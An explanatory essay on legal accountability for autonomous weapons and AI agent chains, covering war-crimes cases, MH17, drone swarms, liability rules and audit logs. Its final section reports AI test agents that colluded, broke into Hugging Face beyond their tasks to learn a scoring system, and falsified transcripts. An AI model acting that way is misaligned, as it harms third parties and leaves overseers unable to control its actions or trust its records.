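Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they often infer intent from the weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The Orkan was unguided and carried 288 bomblets. At about 50 kilometres, near the limit of its range, it could land a kilometre from its aiming point in any direction. Martić's lawyers argued that there were military targets in Zagreb, but the tribunal found that the rocket could not hit a specific target at that distance and that those involved knew the rocket's effects.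 It concluded that he had attacked civilians and in 2007 sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

This kind of inference has limits. In 2011 the same tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target. The appeal judges acquitted him the next year, by three votes to two, because nothing in the evidence justified the 200-metre figure.

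A missile with a good seeker would give prosecutors much less evidence of intent than the Orkan did. If it finds a warship 98 times out of 100, a court can hardly infer from the other two shots that the crew wanted to hit ferries. The inference would be stronger against a commander who had learned that the seeker could not distinguish ferries from frigates in a certain strait and kept using it there.

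### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility looks like an easier route to a conviction. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court can convict a military commander if:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime,
2. the commander knew about it or should have known, and
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

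The words "should have known" make this close to a negligence standard. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule for commanders who had information that should have alerted them. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* traces the idea to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines.

Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. A loitering munition has no guilty mind, so if it dives on a school bus, it has committed no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent. A duty to punish a munition also makes no sense. The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate misuses the weapon, for example if an operator sends munitions over a refugee camp and the commander knows and does nothing.

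The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that command responsibility fails for such weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key mechanism for holding commanders liable when they field a system with foreseeable defects. The first claim is closer to current law. Fielding such a system would be a sensible new offence, but a commander charged with it would be answering for their own decision to use a defective weapon, as under the rule that treats the launch as the attack.

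Schieman makes a moral case for that kind of liability using the example of Steven Green, an American private who murdered an Iraqi family during a deployment that began in 2005. Green had earlier told a combat stress team that he had no interests "other than killing Iraqis", and his superiors let him keep serving. In Schieman's view, they were to blame for sending out someone incapable of killing only legitimate targets, and would have been negligent even if Green had never found an opportunity to murder anyone. A commander who fields a weapon without finding out what it can distinguish makes a similar mistake.

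### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Their makers cannot fully predict them, because the machines go on changing their own rules while in use. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Taken together, the two articles yield this argument:

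1. Armies may fight only if someone can fairly take the blame for each wrongful killing.
2. People deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control.
3. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses a target, neither its programmer nor its commander could foresee or control that choice.
4. The weapon cannot take the blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So nobody can take the blame, and armies should not use such weapons.

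The argument applies to fewer weapons than its popularity suggests. As Schieman points out, Sparrow sees no new problem in self-guided weapons as long as an operator selects the targets. Sparrow is worried about machines with something like beliefs and values. The Harpy compares radar signals with a list whose contents its makers and users know.

The claim that commanders lack control is the easiest to dispute. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, since soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them. His example of a machine is the CAPTOR mine, which must have had some error rate, but officers chose where and when to lay it and could keep it away from civilian traffic. A commander would set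 similar limits for a more capable weapon, and would be accountable for setting them badly.

But when many people share responsibility, each can have too little of it to be convicted, as happened after the Black Hawk shootdown. Schieman also concedes that holding commanders to account for a machine's choices may seem unfair, and answers "so much the worse for fairness". A criminal judge cannot give that answer, because a prison sentence requires personal guilt, though a moral philosopher or an admiral deciding whom to dismiss perhaps can.

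Recklessness is a better answer to the claim that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee. Someone who fires a rifle through a closed door cannot foresee whom the bullet will hit, but can foresee that it may hit someone. A commander can likewise know how often a weapon errs without knowing when it will. Suppose that it attacks a civilian object once in every 100 launches. Over a campaign of 200 launches, the chance of at least one such attack is

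$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Each launch is 99 percent likely to go well, but the commander can be fairly sure that the campaign as a whole will kill civilians by mistake. The commander would probably not be convicted under Article 30, because a trial would concern one launch, and a 1 percent risk is far below virtual certainty. Under *Galić*, guilt would depend on whether taking that risk was reckless, given what the commander stood to gain and whether a safer weapon was available. Accepting some risk cannot be a crime in itself, because artillery and human pilots have error rates too.

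The demand that someone take the blame for every wrongful killing is more plausible if a state can take it. State responsibility often requires no proof of intent, and a court need not find out which officer made the mistake. What soldiers do in their official capacity already counts as the state's conduct, and that includes launching a weapon. This is a reply to the doubt, raised in the Lieber Institute's essay, that a court could attribute a machine's unpredictable behaviour to a state. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems, proposes a related remedy, a mechanism for imputing accountability when no individual can bear it. Sparrow could object that a state feels no guilt and that its taxpayers bear the cost. That is true, but it narrows his conclusion to the lack of anyone to punish, because the victims could still bring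 a claim against the state.

Hardly anyone thinks the machine itself can take the blame. Under the 2019 UN principle, humans must retain responsibility because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow would agree that it cannot be transferred, but he doubts that humans can always retain responsibility.

### Whether soldiers leave the same gap

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who get frightened and tired and see what they expect to see. He thinks the weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. As Bo quotes him, a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" is not a criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, so civilians can already die without anyone going to prison. A gap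 in criminal responsibility therefore counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that exists with soldiers. Heller expects it to be smaller because he thinks the weapons will misidentify fewer targets.

Bo accepts that the gap already exists but does not think we should treat it as inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine error. Armies mostly combine people and software, so an error may start with a labelled image, pass through a program that recommends targets, and end with an officer who trusts the recommendation. She cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. One of the magazine's sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. It is hard to say whether a wrongful strike approved this way is a human error or a machine error. She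 adds that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that soldiers have biases too, and are harder to correct than machines. He concedes that machines may not be suited to close fighting in cities for decades, if ever, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He also argues that psychologists have studied human error well enough for us to compare soldiers with machines.

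Part of the disagreement comes from treating the size of the gap as a matter of accuracy alone. The number of mistaken attacks for which nobody answers is

$$D = N e u$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $e$ the share that hit the wrong target, and $u$ the share of those errors for which nobody answers. Suppose that soldiers make 1,000 attacks, of which 4 percent are mistaken, and that nobody answers for 80 percent of the mistakes. That makes 32. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate but investigators can trace so little that $u$ rises to 95 percent, the number is 19, and Heller is right. If the weapons are so cheap and quick that the army makes 2,000 attacks, it is 38. These figures are invented, but the real ones could plausibly fall on either side.

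Heller is right that the gap is old. The F-15 pilots over Iraq checked the helicopters by eye, and the case still ended without a conviction. But the gap's age is little reason to leave the law as it is. Bo expects courts to move away from direct intent and ask whether the accused knew of a risk, or failed to supervise a system they should have watched. No court had tried such a case when she wrote. She also worries that judges would then blame the nearest operator, as investigators have done after some aircraft accidents. A recklessness standard would be fairer if prosecutors applied it to the people who had read the test reports, who are usually officers and officials rather than operators.

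### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Buk uses semi-active homing, so unlike with a fire-and-forget weapon, the radar on the launch vehicle had to stay pointed at the airliner until the missile reached it. People were therefore involved until impact, but no court has established who they were.

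A Dutch court tried four men, none of whom it found to have been in the vehicle's crew. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the case file did not show what the crew did, who ordered the launch or why. The court convicted three of the men of murder and of causing the aircraft to crash, and acquitted the fourth:

| Defendant | Position among the separatists | Part in the deployment | Verdict |
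|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Dubinskiy | Senior commander | Arranged for the Buk to come from Russia and directed its transport | Guilty |
| Leonid Kharchenko | Dubinskiy's subordinate | Escorted it and had it guarded at the launch site | Guilty |
| Igor Girkin | Highest military commander | No proof that he knew of this Buk before the launch, but he could decide whether his forces used one | Guilty |
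| Oleg Pulatov | Area commander | Knew of the Buk, but had no power over its use | Not guilty |

The court regarded Dubinskiy and Kharchenko as co-perpetrators because the launch depended on what they did. It judged Girkin and Pulatov under a Dutch doctrine called functional perpetration, which requires that the accused accepted the crime and had the power to decide whether it would happen. Girkin may not have known about the Buk before the launch, but he had asked Moscow for anti-aircraft weapons, his forces had already shot down aircraft, and he helped get the Buk out of the country afterwards. The court convicted him because he had accepted such a crime and could have stopped it. It acquitted Pulatov, who knew about the Buk and had accepted its deployment, because he could not override Dubinskiy's orders.

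The crew probably thought they were firing at a military aircraft. The court held that this did not remove their intent, because they had meant to destroy an aircraft and kill the people in it. The Public Prosecution Service (2021) had argued that the offence of crashing an aircraft applies equally to military and civilian aircraft. According to *The MH17 Judgment and Its Legal Implications*, however, Russia told the International Court of Justice that a similar offence in an aviation safety treaty requires intent to destroy a civilian aircraft.

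The Dutch reasoning would not apply to most missile crews. A lawful combatant may shoot down a military aircraft, so an honest mistake matters a great deal in such a person's case. The Dutch court found that Russia controlled the separatists, which would normally help them claim combatant status, but both Russia and the separatists denied it. The court therefore treated them as civilians, who had no right to fire at any aircraft.

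The three did not attend the trial. They received life sentences, and the compensation came to more than 16 million euros (District Court of The Hague, *Summary of the day in court*, 2022). Neither Russia nor Ukraine extradites its own citizens, so the men risk arrest only if they travel elsewhere (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *‘Russia and murder are the two keywords’*, 2022). Nobody appealed, and the verdict is final.

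In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Russia's own responsibility. Its press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), says that someone intentionally fired the missile, most likely in the mistaken belief that the aircraft was military. The judges did not need to decide who fired it, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists. Russia's denial, which had deprived the three men of their defence in The Hague, did not protect Russia before this court.

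The mistake was no defence for Russia either. The judges called mistakes "very common in armed conflict" and asked whether the attackers had first taken all feasible precautions (Khachatryan, 2025, *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*). A Buk launch vehicle working alone cannot distinguish airliners from military aircraft. Using one that way breaks the law of war unless someone identifies the target by other means, and the court found that Russia had taken no measures to identify it. The court also found that placing the weapon under a busy air route without warning Ukraine or closing the airspace was a separate violation.

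This second finding would apply equally to a fire-and-forget missile or a loitering munition, because it concerns a decision made before anyone saw a target. Such decisions also leave evidence. Investigators traced the Buk's journey through intercepted calls, photographs and phone-mast data, though they never learned what happened inside the vehicle.

Relatives of three victims also sued Ukraine for leaving the route open. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was at 33,000. In *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights declared their applications inadmissible. The court has not yet set the compensation that Russia owes, and Russia left the convention in 2022, so the families may wait a long time to be paid.

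### Who decides in a drone swarm

In the MH17 case, a few people had organised the deployment of one weapon, and investigators could work out what each had done. A swarm of drones that coordinate their attacks would be harder. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) summarises a 2022 SIPRI study on why responsibility for autonomous weapons is hard to trace:

- Lawyers disagree about how the existing rules apply to them.
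- Unpredictable software makes older disputes about who is to blame worse.
- So many people contribute, from programmers to commanders, that no one of them seems responsible.
- Commanders cannot easily foresee what the system will do when they commit to using it.

Better engineering could help with the last of these, but the others need decisions by governments and armed forces.

The essay then describes three ways a swarm can arrive at an attack. In a unanimous swarm, the drones strike only when a target meets every drone's own threshold. In a mass attack, planners accept that many drones will fail and count on enough getting through. In a swarm with a leader, one drone coordinates and the others follow. According to the essay, small Ukrainian teams early in the war worked somewhat like the unanimous model, Ukraine's later operations moved towards mass attacks, and Russian long-range strikes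 have used leaders.

Suppose that five drones come across a civilian truck, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a military one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attacks it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.001\% \qquad 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\% \qquad 10\%$$

for the unanimous swarm, for a mass attack in which each drone acts on its own judgement, and for the swarm with a leader, where all five would then follow. The first figure is far too optimistic in practice, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. But the officers who choose between these designs are choosing how much risk civilians will run, long before anyone launches a drone.

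According to the essay, the unanimous model is the easiest to investigate because a commander can point to a recorded confirmation for each drone. That holds only if people gave the confirmations. If five programs gave them, investigators would have a record but no one to question. In a mass attack, no single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful, so investigators would have to study the plan. If one drone leads the others, they can start with whoever set its parameters and ask whether that person understood what the other drones would do.

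Good records would help in every case. They could include how confident the system was, which sensors disagreed and how often its assessment changed, but they could not show whether the sensors were right. If an enemy had fed the swarm false data for weeks, the logs might still look normal, so the essay recommends that armies also protect and record the incoming data.

It calls the 2019 principle "a destination, not a route". That also describes the Geneva talks fairly well, since the review conference of November 2026 extended the experts' 2026 deadline to 2028 without promising binding rules. In the meantime, the paper suggests using the Article 36 weapons review. Before a swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to say where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. This is a good test, and a reviewer who cannot answer should withhold approval. But states rarely publish these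 reviews, so victims of a wrongful strike may be unable to find out whether a reviewer applied the test.

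## How AI agents pass work on, and who answers for it now

When a company books a lorry through AI agents, a bad decision can be as hard to trace as one made by a drone swarm. The main agent gives part of the job to a subagent, which makes a tool call, a request to outside software such as a payment service. Often nobody approves the individual steps. Under present law, software cannot have legal obligations, so a person or company has to answer for what an agent does. It is less clear which one, especially when the agents in a chain belong to different companies.

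### A freight booking

Suppose that a cheese maker's logistics manager asks an agent to send twelve pallets of soft cheese from Rotterdam to Milan by Friday, in a refrigerated lorry, for at most €4,000. The cheese maker is the deployer, the organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it its permissions. The booking then goes like this:

1. The main agent splits the job into choosing and paying a haulier, preparing the papers and telling the customer.
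2. It starts a subagent with a short brief: find and book the cheapest haulier for twelve pallets of food, Rotterdam to Milan by Friday, under €4,000. The brief leaves out the refrigeration.
3. The subagent collects quotes and picks a haulier that offers an ordinary lorry for €2,900.
4. The subagent calls the payment tool, which compares the price with the ceiling and pays.
5. The lorry arrives on time with €30,000 worth of spoiled cheese.

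| Link | Information it has | Permission it holds | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Cargo, refrigeration, deadline, ceiling | To spend the company's money | The original request |
| Main agent | The full request | To spend up to €4,000 and start subagents | Its plan and the brief, if the deployer keeps them |
| Subagent | The brief and the quotes | To choose a haulier and call the payment tool | The quotes and its choice, perhaps with a reason |
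| Payment tool | Payee, amount, ceiling | To pay any amount up to the ceiling | An exact, dated transaction |
| Haulier | The order | None from the cheese maker beyond the order | Order confirmation and delivery note |

The record of the payment is excellent because banks and tax inspectors need it. The mistake happened in the brief, a few lines of text that one program sent to another, and the cheese maker may not have kept it. The €4,000 price ceiling in the permissions didn't help either, because the wrong lorry cost €2,900.

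Longer chains make such omissions more likely. If a request contains $k$ conditions and each has a probability $q$ of surviving each handoff, the chance that all of them survive $n$ handoffs is

$$P = q^{kn}$$

With ten conditions and $q$ at 99 percent, this is about 90 percent after one handoff and 67 percent after four. Real omissions are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

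The booking went wrong even though the payment was valid and the haulier was honest. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' purchases, separates six questions about such a transaction. The first few are easy to answer here. The agent had authority to spend the money (authorization), it ordered an ordinary lorry (execution), and the lorry did not meet the manager's request (performance). The cause was the incomplete brief (attribution), and the loss was €30,000. The last question is who pays (settlement).

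Tool logs show what an agent requested, payment systems show that money moved, and digital mandates (signed records of what a user has allowed) show that the agent had permission. As de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out, none of these shows whether the agent did what the user wanted. Both work for a company developing a system to fill this gap, so they have an interest in stressing it, but the cheese maker would certainly face it.

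### Why the software cannot take the blame

Air Canada came close to blaming its software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot had also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

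A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

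The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot could only give information, not buy anything. American law had already dealt with software that makes contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets programs form a contract between their users even if no human looked at the terms. So the cheese maker can't refuse to pay the haulier merely because no employee saw the order, at least under American law.

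California now prohibits the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a union federation and a group campaigning on technology and democracy supported the bill, while the industry association TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it.

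AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would otherwise not have been. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. If a customer fell ill from the spoiled cheese and sued in California, the cheese maker could not argue in its defence that its agent had chosen the lorry by itself, but it could argue that the agent's developer had hidden a known fault.

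The argument that AB 316 prohibits may be hard to distinguish from one that it allows. A developer who can't say "the agent did this on its own" may instead say "no reasonable developer could have foreseen that the agent would do this". The second argument is at least about the developer's own conduct, and the plaintiff can answer it with test results and earlier complaints. That is probably the law's main benefit, since a defence based only on the software's autonomy was unlikely to succeed anyway.

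The European Union takes another approach in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent.

Several of its rules suit AI agents. Makers remain responsible for defects that their software updates introduce. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. This would help people in the position of the missile victims whose lawyers could not get access to the software, provided the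 software was secret only for commercial reasons.

The cheese maker still could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. If a household's agent had ordered insulin without cooling and a patient had fallen ill, the patient could sue the agent's maker. A court would then have to decide whether an agent that drops one condition in a hundred is defective. The test is whether it offers the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody knows yet what that is for an AI agent.

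The directive also contains little about deployers, who are usually not the makers. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025. Claims against deployers therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary negligence and contract law.

### Subagents in agency law

The word "subagent" is much older than AI. In the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a subagent is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work for the principal, the person they both serve. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, sets out the rule:

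- The agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's actual or apparent authority.
- What the subagent does within that authority binds the principal, just as if the agent had done it.
- The agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The rule would work well if the cheese maker had hired a human freight broker, and the broker had passed the job to a colleague at another firm with the same incomplete brief. The cheese maker would have to pay the haulier, but it could claim the value of the cheese from the broker, who could not avoid liability by blaming the colleague.

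The rule assumes that the agent and the subagent are legal persons, who can owe duties and pay damages. The *Restatement* states that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So if both AI agents belong to the cheese maker, then in law the company used a tool to order the wrong lorry, and neither AI agent counts as a broker or a colleague. The company bears the loss unless it has a claim against whoever supplied the tool, and suppliers' contracts often limit such claims to a small sum.

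The rule becomes useful again when different companies run the agents. Suppose a freight-booking firm runs the main agent and hires a data company, whose subagent selects the haulier. The two companies can then be agent and subagent in the legal sense, and the booking firm may have to answer to the cheese maker for the data company's mistakes. But the booking firm may deny in its terms of service that it acts as anyone's agent, and a court would have to decide whether that matches what the firm does.

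When an agent finds its own subagents in an online marketplace, the cheese maker may never have heard of the company that runs them, let alone agreed to use it. Under the *Restatement*, the first question is whether the booking firm had authority to appoint anybody. The manager's request for a lorry doesn't settle this, but a line in the contract could.

Some people have suggested making AI systems legal persons instead. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission didn't propose one. Such a status would fit the subagent rule well but might help victims very little. An agent with no money could not pay for the cheese, and a company could give its riskiest work to agents that own nothing.

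### Taking on liability or stopping to ask

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed proposal for allocating liability along a chain. It defines delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Current AI agents have a wide zone, since they tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent may therefore act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor", as the freight subagent did when it didn't ask whether the food needed cooling.

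Part of the proposed answer is for each agent to pass on only the access that a subtask requires. A subagent that compares hauliers needs to read quotes, but it doesn't need to make payments. If the main agent had kept the payment permission, somebody could have programmed it to check the chosen lorry against the manager's request before paying.

They also want liability to follow contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. When C's failure costs A money, A claims from B, and B can then claim from C. B also has to check C's work and send A signed evidence of the check. This is close to the subagent rule in agency law, and it has the same advantage for A, who needs to know only B.

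A human at the start of a long chain still can't be expected to inspect the fifth subagent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points set by contract in advance at which an agent must do one of two things:

1. accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against subagents' failures, or
2. stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

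They want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. In the freight example, the firebreak would naturally go just before the payment.

An agent is software and can't really accept liability, so the first option works only if the company that runs it has agreed to pay. That company would compare its fee with the expected loss. If a booking has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining €30,000 worth of cheese, the expected loss is €150. A firm that charges €40 per booking would lose money on average by accepting liability, so its agent would stop and ask. With the same chance of ruining a €500 load of gravel, the expected loss is €2.50, which the firm could easily accept. The firebreak thus makes somebody price the risk before a loss occurs, which present practice often does not.

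Stopping to ask is easier but helps only if the question includes the details that matter. The manager would probably approve "Pay €2,900 for transport to Milan?" but would not approve "Pay €2,900 for an unrefrigerated lorry?" The wording also affects liability, because the first question might let the booking firm argue that she had accepted the lorry.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability, which is Elish's moral crumple zone, and against sending people so many requests that they approve them without reading. They would let routine tasks run and interrupt people only when a task is important or uncertain. That seems right, but the freight subagent had no reason to be uncertain, because its brief was clear, though wrong. Only comparing the brief with the original request would have revealed the error.

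Under the proposal, the party that takes on a task also puts up a deposit, and the party that assigned it can challenge the result within a set period by putting up a matching sum. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't resolve. A deposit makes money available without making software a legal person, but it has to be large enough to cover the loss. A deposit equal to the price of the booking would cover less than a tenth of the cheese. If the customer opened the pallets after the period had ended, the cheese maker would get nothing from the deposit, though the mistake would still damage the agent's reputation score.

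Firebreaks are a proposed design, and companies would have to agree to use them. A large deployer could insist on them in its contracts now, but a small cheese maker would have to accept whatever terms the booking firm offered. That is a reason for legislators to require firebreaks for some kinds of payment.

### How much of a chain can an auditor recover?

Contracts of this kind depend on evidence. B can recover money from C only if B can show that C made the mistake. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable unless its records let an outsider reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and assign responsibility. They list five properties that the records need:

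| Property | Auditor's question | What the freight record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The brief, the order and the payment, with their contents |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The ceiling and the refrigeration requirement, alongside the order |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Every link from the manager to the payment |
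| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a piece of information and none of the relevant entries contains it, the third result is unavoidable. They admit the proof is simple, but it matters in practice. If the cheese maker's log never records the type of lorry, no number of entries about prices will show whether the agent followed the refrigeration rule.

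For responsibility they propose two measures. Attribution Completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links recovered. Suppose that the cheese maker's agents made 200 bookings, each with a chain of four links: manager, main agent, subagent and payment tool. For 150 of them the record is complete. For the other 50 it shows only the subagent and the payment tool. Then

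$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\% \qquad \text{Depth} = \frac{150 \times 4 + 50 \times 2}{200} = 3.5$$

Nobody can tell who asked for a quarter of the bookings, even though the depth is 3.5 out of 4. Nian and colleagues sensibly make completeness, not depth, a condition for calling a system auditable, and use depth as a diagnostic. Completeness can also mislead if the missing chains are the ones that matter. For example, an agent that finds an unusual subagent in a marketplace is more likely both to go wrong and to leave a gap in the log.

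One scheme grades the integrity of records from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry also contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures that an outsider can check. No level guarantees that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

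Keeping better records seems to add little delay. In one study, checking each action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which nobody booking a lorry would notice. The study also found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source projects. That suggests many systems lack the basic security that trustworthy records need, though it does not measure how much of a chain those systems preserve. In other experiments, the researchers could partly recover information about responsibility when the usual logs were missing.

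Their main claim is too strong as a statement about the law. The tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible even though it never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A customer who deals with one company often doesn't need to know which component failed. The records matter much more when that company later tries to recover its money from a supplier, and to anyone trying to prevent the same failure.

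An audit may also identify only the component that made the mistake, while a court needs a person to hold responsible. The cheese maker could learn that the main agent dropped a word without learning whether the developer tested the agent badly or the cheese maker's own staff had set it to keep briefs short. Finding that out also requires records of the decisions people made.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

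In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The best public account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

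OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Those agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

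The agents also delegated extensively. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this one. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

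Under current law, it hardly matters which of the 700 agents led and which followed, though prosecutors would have wanted to know this if the agents had been people. OpenAI ran all of them, and they never passed work to another legal person, which makes the case simpler than the freight booking with its three companies. How the agents passed work to one another still matters to engineers who want to prevent another attack.

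The records were good enough to establish the outline of what happened, but they fell short of what the law needs. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified, though METR saw this only on a small scale. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so numerous and long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from METR's data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

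METR examined only the agents. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside METR's remit. The report is therefore not enough to determine whether anyone at OpenAI was negligent. That would depend on who approved the test, what they knew about the models and what warnings they had seen.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has since published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It describes the agents' behaviour as a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, but does not blame the agents in a way that would excuse the company.

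California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous and did so without proper oversight. The state thus places the fault in a decision made before the attack, as the law does for a missile launch. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

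These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them in court. If it does, AB 316 should prevent it from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, at least if the law covers suits the state brings on the public's behalf. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Its statement that every major lab faces the problem might not help that argument, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

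The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that interferes with the rights of the public at large. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Smalley, the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

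Those penalties could be trivial or large, depending on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents instead would raise that to $1.75 million. Counting every user who saw a misleading promise about safety could produce a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models may matter more than a penalty of $200,000 or $1.75 million.

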